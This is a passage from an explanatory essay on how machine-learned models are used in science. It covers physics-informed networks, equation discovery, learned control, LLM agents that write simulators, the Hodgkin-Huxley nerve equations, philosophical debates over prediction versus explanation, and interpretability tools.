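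loss = average of (m · dv/dt − m · g + k · v²)² + (speed at the start)²

The first term is zero if the predicted speeds obey the equation at every moment checked, and the second is zero if the ball starts at rest. Training the network requires no recorded falls.

Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues (2023) compared physics-informed neural networks with the finite element method on six problems in *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?* The finite element method, the standard approach, divides an object into small pieces and solves for all of them together. The networks didn't beat it on solution time and accuracy, though some were faster at giving values at new points once trained. McGreivy and Hakim checked 60 randomly chosen papers that used these networks for fluids and found that only seven compared the networks' speed with that of standard solvers.

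The approach is better suited to equations with hundreds of variables, such as some in finance and control theory. A grid with just ten points for each of 100 variables would need 10¹⁰⁰ points, while a network can learn from a sample. Engineers can also add a few measurements to the loss and let training estimate an unknown number in the equation, such as k. McGreivy and Hakim report some success with such problems, but note that the networks don't appear to outperform alternatives there either.

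A small loss can be misleading when choosing between networks. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, studied problems with two unknown quantities linked by a definition, as a car's speed is the rate at which its position changes. One version of each network was designed so that the definition always held, while the other was only penalized for breaking it. The second version could satisfy the main equation more easily by outputting two quantities that didn't match. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, the network that broke the definition had the smaller equation error, so choosing by that error would have picked the wrong network. Musah gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 in these pairs, and a larger weight might make this less common. In a separate test with a weight of 1, the network broke the definition by less, but still by too much to pass the check.

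Musah also added a term that pulled the solution towards swirls in four chosen places. The network passed every check. When Musah then removed the force meant to drive the flow, 95% of the swirling remained, so it had come from the added term rather than the physics. *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (2026) reports a related problem in a network that refines its answer in repeated rounds. The equation error fell and then levelled off, but the true error reached a minimum and began to rise.

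### Recovering the equation itself

A program can also search for a formula. In sparse regression, a person lists possible terms and the program finds weights for them, keeping as many weights as possible at zero:

drag = c₁ × v + c₂ × v² + c₃ × v³

The two measurements of the pod fit 0.5 × v² perfectly. They also fit 3.33 × v + 0.0167 × v³, which predicts 1,200 N at 40 m/s instead of 800 N. Sparse regression selects the first formula because it has fewer terms. A third measurement at 30 m/s would show whether that choice is right.

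Symbolic regression, which Vafa and colleagues used on their planet network, builds formulas from operations such as addition, multiplication and square roots, so it doesn't need a list of terms. In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark tested the program AI Feynman on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It recovered all 100, compared with 71 for the best earlier software. The test was far easier than real research, because the program had the right variables and data calculated from the equations.

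Pablo Lemos and colleagues came closer to real research in 2022, when they trained a network on 30 years of the motions of the Sun, planets and large moons. They then used symbolic regression on the forces it had learned. The result was equivalent to Newton's law of gravity, which the other planet network had failed to find. But Lemos's team had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into their network.

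Vinuesa, Cinnella and colleagues warn in *Decoding complexity through machine learning is redefining scientific discovery* that these searches get exponentially harder as the number of possibilities grows. Building an interpretable formula into a network doesn't avoid the problem. Huang and colleagues reran a published network designed to learn how a disturbance at one point affects every other point. In a controlled test, its predictions were almost perfect, but the function it learned differed from the true one by 30–47%.

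### Learning to control a machine

In control, engineers can count the trials that a model saves. Suppose the pod's drag is the only force that an engine has to overcome to hold 30 m/s. The drag law then gives the required thrust without any trials, as 0.5 × 30² = 450 N. A controller without a model has to find the thrust by trial and error. If it starts with a range of 0 to 800 N and halves the range after each trial, it needs seven trials to narrow the range to about 6 N, and it has to start again for the next speed.

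A program can learn the model from data instead of using a hand-built one. In 2011 Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen's program learned to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart after 17.5 seconds of practice. It fitted a model of how the cart and pole move and used that to improve its controller between attempts. In 2018 Kurtland Chua and colleagues tested a similar idea on a simulated running robot. Their program needed about an eighth as much practice as one leading method that learned without a model, and less than a hundredth as much as another. A program that plans with a learned model can go wrong by exploiting the model's errors, so both programs estimated the uncertainty in their model's predictions.

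Needing fewer trials matters less when trials are quick and easy to run, so many robots practise by trial and error inside a simulator that people wrote from the laws of mechanics. In 2019 OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated practice to train a neural network to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. The network contained no equations, but all its training examples were generated by the simulator's equations. Because no simulator matches reality exactly, the developers randomly varied properties such as friction and the size of the cube, so that the network had to cope with the full range. The real hand finished the cube about 60% of the time from moderate scrambles and 20% from the hardest ones.

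Engineers can also use real data to learn a correction to the simulator. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich trained a racing drone this way in 2023. They recorded a few real flights, learned the differences between the simulator and reality, added them to the simulator, and continued training. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It could fail if conditions such as the lighting differed from those in training, and the human pilots were better at continuing after a crash.

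### If AI can write the simulation

One reason to train a network is that simulations take experts a long time to write. Language models now do part of that work. *PDE-SHARP* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes an ordinary numerical solver for an equation, then debugs and refines it. Foam-Agent, developed by Ling Yue and colleagues in 2025, turns a plain-English description into input files for OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid simulator. It then runs the simulator and uses the error messages to repair the files. It succeeded on 88% of 110 test cases.

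Agents can also run long research projects cheaply. One team's agents did so in the virtual-cell contest, although they built statistical models rather than mechanistic ones. Vinuesa and colleagues describe agents that could propose a hypothesis, write code to test it, analyse the result and try again.

This could lead engineers to rely more on equations wherever people already know them. McGreivy and Hakim blame weak baselines partly on machine-learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods. In the example of the drifting substance, the better method was about 240 times as fast as the one in the original paper. An agent that reliably picked the better method would remove much of the reason for training a network. *PDE-SHARP* cautions that its solvers are hard to compare fairly with networks, because its solvers were debugged repeatedly, while the networks' scores came from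 earlier papers with different conditions.

Engineers can check a solver without trusting whoever wrote it. They choose a solution, work out what forces would produce it, run the solver with those forces, and check whether the error shrinks at the expected rate on finer grids. When Musah tested a reference solver this way, the error on the finest grids fell by a factor of about 2.5 each time the grid spacing shrank by a factor of 1.6, as theory predicts for that method. An agent could run the same test on its own code in minutes.

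Such a test shows that the program solves its equations correctly, but not that the equations describe the machine. A program that correctly computes 0.5 × v² still predicts 800 N for a pod whose drag has fallen to 320 N. Engineers need wind tunnel measurements to discover that error or to find an equation for a new kind of flow, and cheaper code doesn't make those measurements cheaper. For a human cell, where most of the equations are missing, measurements are the larger part of the cost.

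## What is lost when a prediction comes without an explanation?

An engineer who predicts drag from a law can check the arithmetic by hand, apply the law to another shape, and use an odd reading to find a fault. An engineer who gets only the number from a network could lack a short statement to reason with, a theory that applies to new problems, a warning of when to distrust the answer, a way to trace a failure, or ideas about what to study next.

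### A theory of the nerve impulse

Nerve cells send signals as jumps in voltage that last about a thousandth of a second. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for these jumps, based on experiments with an unusually thick nerve fibre from the squid. The main equation is

C · dV/dt = I − g₁ · (V − 50) − g₂ · (V + 77) − g₃ · (V + 54)

V is the voltage inside the fibre relative to the outside, in millivolts. C is the charge needed to change V, and I is any current from an electrode. The other terms are the sodium, potassium and general leak currents through the fibre's wall. Each g measures how easily its current passes, and each number is the voltage at which that current would stop. Three more equations describe gates in the wall. When the voltage rises, some sodium gates open quickly and others shut soon afterwards, while potassium gates open slowly.

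If the gates stayed as they were at any moment, the voltage would settle at a weighted average:

V = (50 · g₁ − 77 · g₂ − 54 · g₃) / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

The resting values in this table are close to Hodgkin and Huxley's, and the others are rough illustrations.

| State of the fibre | Sodium g₁ | Potassium g₂ | Leak g₃ | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.3 | −65 |
| Sodium gates open | 30 | 2 | 0.3 | +41 |
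| Sodium gates shut, potassium gates open | 0 | 10 | 0.3 | −76 |
| Poison blocks the sodium gates | 0 | 0.37 | 0.3 | −67 |

A person can reason with this. A small stimulus opens a few sodium gates, the sodium that enters raises the voltage, and the higher voltage opens more gates, so the voltage rises rapidly. Then the sodium gates shut and potassium brings the voltage back down. The last row shows that a fibre with blocked sodium gates can't fire. In 1964 Toshio Narahashi and colleagues found that pufferfish poison blocks these gates.

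The equations could answer such questions partly because Hodgkin and Huxley fitted them to data from interventions. They used an electronic circuit to hold the voltage at chosen values, do(V = v), and measured the current. They then calculated the impulse in a fibre whose voltage was free to change, a case they had not used in the fitting. The calculated impulse travelled at 18.8 metres per second, and the real one at 21.2.

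Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations was no evidence for the gates they had imagined, because different equations might have fitted as well. That left other biologists with something to look for. Hodgkin and Huxley had raised the variable for potassium gates to the fourth power, as if four parts had to move before the gate opened, and biologists later found that the potassium channel has four matching parts.

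### Do short theories carry over better?

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay on a neuroscience news site, describes a theory as a compressed account of many observations. People can run a model with four variables in their heads, but not a large network. The essay concedes, though, that governments don't pay for research so that scientists can enjoy understanding things. The US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation together receive more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times as much as the national arts agency. If predictions alone led to new drugs, the public would probably be satisfied.

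The stronger argument for short theories is that people can reuse them. In 1962 Denis Noble adapted Hodgkin and Huxley's nerve equations to heart muscle, where an impulse lasts hundreds of times as long. The Transmitter cites drift-diffusion models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. Psychologists developed them to explain choices and reaction times, and neuroscientists later used them to explain why the activity of some brain cells ramps up before a decision.

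People picked out these successes afterwards, and many short theories have led to nothing. Learned models can also work in new cases, and weather networks have forecast heat greater than London had ever had. The fairest comparison so far is the earlier test of economic models, where the theory's worst errors were much smaller than the learned model's. A short theory is therefore most useful for protecting against large errors in new conditions.

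### Is the closed box the problem?

Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand something by using a model that they don't understand. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that they can. She starts with a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin can stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. People can understand how this happens without following each coin. But Schelling lacked evidence that real people move for this reason, and researchers began to supply it only years later. Sullivan calls this gap "link uncertainty", and argues that it limits understanding more than a model's opacity does.

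She supports this by comparing three networks that are equally hard to inspect:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, so the link is strong and the network can help explain why a mole needs a biopsy.
- Another predicts diseases from medical records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. It may be tracking doctors' decisions as well as disease.
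- A third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also relied on grooming and photographic style, which have nothing to do with such hormones.

Critics reply that Schelling wrote his rule himself and so knew what the model was doing, whereas nobody knows the rule inside a network. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, review this reply along with stricter views. Some philosophers hold that explanation requires causes, which a network that finds correlations can't provide. Others add that the more parameters a model has, the harder it is to arrange its parts into a causal story. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, accepts that learned models have a solid link to data but thinks people don't know the mechanism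 that produces the pattern.

Jensen's account fits the earlier cases best. The imaginary hospital's death rates were accurate but misleading because severity had produced the pattern. Sullivan is right that looking inside a network wouldn't have shown whether its clues were causes. But in her skin cancer example, most of the understanding comes from what doctors already knew.

### Simulations are opaque too

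Philosophers worried about opaque computer programs before neural networks became common in science. Paul Humphreys, writing about simulations in 2009, called a process opaque to anyone who doesn't know every element of it that matters for trusting the result. A physics-based weather forecast is opaque in this sense, because no one can follow all the calculations for millions of boxes of air, and some of the numbers in them come from tuning. If opacity ruled out understanding, scientists would not understand much of modern physics.

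A physics-based weather simulation is hard to understand as a whole, but people can still use it to test causes because its parts represent physical processes. For example, a meteorologist who wonders whether condensing water strengthens a storm can switch off the heat it releases, rerun the simulation and compare. In a fully learned weather model, no single weight stands for that heat, so the meteorologist can't switch it off in the same way.

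Whether to trust a prediction is a separate question from whether it explains anything. Buijsman and Durán describe a view called computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a program's results if the program is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes tests against observations, checks that small changes don't greatly alter the results, a record of past success and the judgement of experts. Much of this evidence now exists for machine-learned weather forecasts. It shows that the forecasts deserve belief under tested conditions, but it doesn't explain the weather.

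### A network inside a mechanism

Scientists don't always have to choose between prediction and explanation. In *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology*, Gross examines a 2019 study by David Bartel's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cells copy genes into messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making proteins. MicroRNAs, which are about 22 letters long, bind to these messages and make them break down sooner. Biologists wanted to know which messages each microRNA affects, but simple letter-matching rules predicted this badly.

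Bartel's group measured how tightly six microRNAs bind to 262,144 short sequences, and trained a network to predict the tightness for other microRNAs. They fed its predictions into equations for the chemistry. In simplified form, the share of time that a site is occupied is

c / (c + K)

where c is the amount of free microRNA and K is high if binding is weak. Suppose c is 1 and a message has two sites, with K equal to 0.25 and 4. The sites are occupied 80% and 20% of the time, so the message carries one microRNA on average. If each bound microRNA adds half the normal rate of breakdown, the message breaks down 1.5 times as fast and its level falls to about 67%.

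The group trained the network and the chemical equations together on the binding measurements and on messenger RNA levels in human cells. For microRNAs left out of training, in a different cell line, the combined model did 50% better than the best earlier tools.

The network doesn't explain why one sequence binds more tightly than another. Gross replies that a laboratory measurement of K wouldn't explain this either, yet biologists would still accept the rest of the account as a mechanism. This is a good reply if the question is how microRNAs control genes, because the network supplies a quantity whose causal role people already understand. The reply wouldn't help someone designing a new kind of molecule to bind tightly. For that purpose, other researchers later used the trained network to estimate how much each letter of a sequence contributes to binding.

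### Distrusting an answer and tracing a fault

An explanation can help people spot a bad model before it fails. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a program that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. They showed some of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the pictures had driven the predictions, only 3 did. The flaw was easy to recognise because people know that snow isn't part of a wolf. When a model makes predictions about a cell or an economy, people may not know which clues are irrelevant.

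Other warnings don't require an explanation. Sullivan notes that the skin cancer network was trained mostly on images from white people, so doctors shouldn't rely on it for other patients. They can learn this from a description of the data. Her later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that people need to know more about how a model reaches its conclusions when an error would do more harm.

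Tracing a fault is harder when several unexplained systems depend on one another. In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, gave the name "intellectual debt" to answers that people use before they know why they work. The traditional example is a drug whose mechanism is unknown. Trials can justify using one such drug, but they seldom test drugs together, and without a theory of how the drugs work, nobody can say which combinations might be harmful. Ten drugs can be combined in 1,013 ways, and twenty in more than a million.

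Zittrain expects the same problem with learned models, because one model's output becomes another's input. Even very simple programs can go wrong together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a used book about flies on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller's program set its price each day at 0.9983 times a rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's. The prices therefore grew by

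0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

or almost 27% a day. At that rate a $40 book passes $1.7 million in 45 days. Each rule was sensible on its own. Eisen could work out what had happened from a few days of prices because each rule was a single multiplication. He would have had much more trouble with two networks that weighed thousands of inputs.

A mechanistic model often provides a check that exposes such faults, as when the energy budget of the climate model SHiELD failed to balance. Zittrain suggests keeping a public record of where people rely on unexplained answers, and storing copies of important data and algorithms for researchers to study later. His argument rests on examples, and nobody has measured how quickly the risk grows, but he describes a risk that tests of individual models can't detect.

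### Do AI tools narrow what scientists study?

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that scientists will fail to notice what they have lost. They describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a subject in depth because they can predict it. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They may also think a tool is neutral when it reflects the views of its developers and the people in its training data.

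Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge. These experiments make the first illusion plausible but didn't test scientists working with AI. The second illusion is easier to check, because publications show what scientists study.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified the 310,957 that used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others. But AI papers covered a range of topics 4.63% narrower than a comparable sample of other papers, and the scientists who followed them up engaged with one another 22% less. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports a larger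 gap on a different measure. In most fields, the five most popular topics' share of papers was 20 percentage points higher among those that used AI.

Neither comparison shows that AI caused the narrowing. Machine learning needs a lot of data, so scientists who already work on popular, data-rich topics are more likely to use it. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared papers from before and after language models came into use, and found that the variety of topics hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It seemed to fall sharply in the health and life sciences, but removing 105 stock phrases eliminated most of that fall.

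The best causal evidence, however, suggests that a tool can open up neglected questions even without explaining its predictions. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used the sudden release of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures in 2021 as a natural experiment. Basic research on proteins that had previously lacked a structure rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one, although early drug development has not yet followed. The result may not extend to other tools, because few of them give researchers something new about so many neglected subjects at once.

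Language models could more directly affect which new questions scientists ask, by suggesting them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of the messages of 1,819 scientists, found that those exploring new directions often ask AI what to investigate. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that AI had generated from puzzles in their own papers. No model proposed that an effect might be absent unless prompted to. A scientist who relied on such suggestions would seldom set out to test whether a supposed cause has no effect.

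### Centaur and the human mind

Psychology offers a direct test of how much a prediction can reveal, because it has many short theories to compare with a learned model. In July 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The data contained more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning by trial and error.

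The researchers held back a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the choices these people made. The error is the average of −log(probability), so lower is better. Centaur's error was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for established psychological theories and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Because e^(−0.44) is 0.64 and e^(−0.56) is 0.57, Centaur typically gave about 64% to the actual choice and the theories gave about 57%. Centaur had a lower error than the theories in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did well on tasks with new stories or altered rules, and on kinds of experiment absent from its training data.

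Critics tested whether Centaur models human thinking or only its results. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some tasks with an order to choose option A. A person would obey, but Centaur often kept choosing the answers that fitted the original task. This intervention on the instructions suggests that some of the model's accuracy came from other patterns in the text.

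Sabrina Namazova and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the main test of Centaur, in which it predicts each choice after seeing the person's earlier ones. If half the people in a study always press the left button and half always press the right, a program that copies each person's previous choice will almost always be correct without explaining why anyone prefers a side. When the team had Centaur produce whole series of choices by itself, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Researchers therefore shouldn't use it in place of human volunteers, a use of AI that Messeri and Crockett warn about.

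Despite these tests, psychologists can still use Centaur to see how much of human behaviour their theories fail to predict. Binz's team did this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. They gave the data to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which proposed that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. The team then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In many of them, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because the best expert liked it. A formula that combined the two considerations predicted choices about as well as Centaur did, and people can read it. The Transmitter's essay says that AI models have not yet learned to explain, but in this case DeepSeek-R1 produced the first version of the explanation.

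### Looking inside the network

Researchers also try to extract explanations from the trained network. The simplest approach is to find which part of an input determines the prediction. In 2023 Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds for their ability to stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that often resists antibiotics. They trained networks on the results, then used the networks to screen 12 million other compounds. For each promising compound, a search program removed atoms to find the smallest piece that the networks still scored highly.

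Compounds sharing a chemical structure that explained the model's predictions formed possible new classes of antibiotic. Researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and one class killed resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice. A chemist can draw and modify the structure, but it didn't show how the compounds kill bacteria. The researchers needed further experiments to show that the compounds disrupt the bacteria's energy supply.

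Other researchers examine a network's internal activity, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. They hope that each pattern has a meaning. Elana Simon and James Zou applied this tool to a network trained on protein sequences and used the patterns to find features missing from protein databases.

Neuroscientists have applied the same tool to a network trained on recordings of brain activity. The Transmitter's essay objects that scientists now understand neither the brain nor the model of it, so they need "scientific models of our scientific models".

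The Transmitter's *Trading places* adds that people who study neural networks have borrowed neuroscience's methods along with their weaknesses. To find which units produce a behaviour, researchers switch some off and see what changes. In the worst case they must try every combination, and 100 units have more than 10³⁰ combinations. Testing only some of them can mislead. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated computer chip one at a time while it ran video games. Disabling certain transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong*, but those transistors weren't specific to that game. They do general arithmetic that the other games happened not to need. Simplified descriptions of a network can also match its behaviour on the training data but not on new data.

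A network is still easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every unit, reset the network to the same state, and repeat an experiment a million times without harming anyone. But a complete explanation of the network would only be a hypothesis about the brain, since two different systems can produce the same recordings. Neuroscientists would have to test it by intervening in living cells, as Hodgkin and Huxley did when they held the voltage of a squid's nerve fixed.
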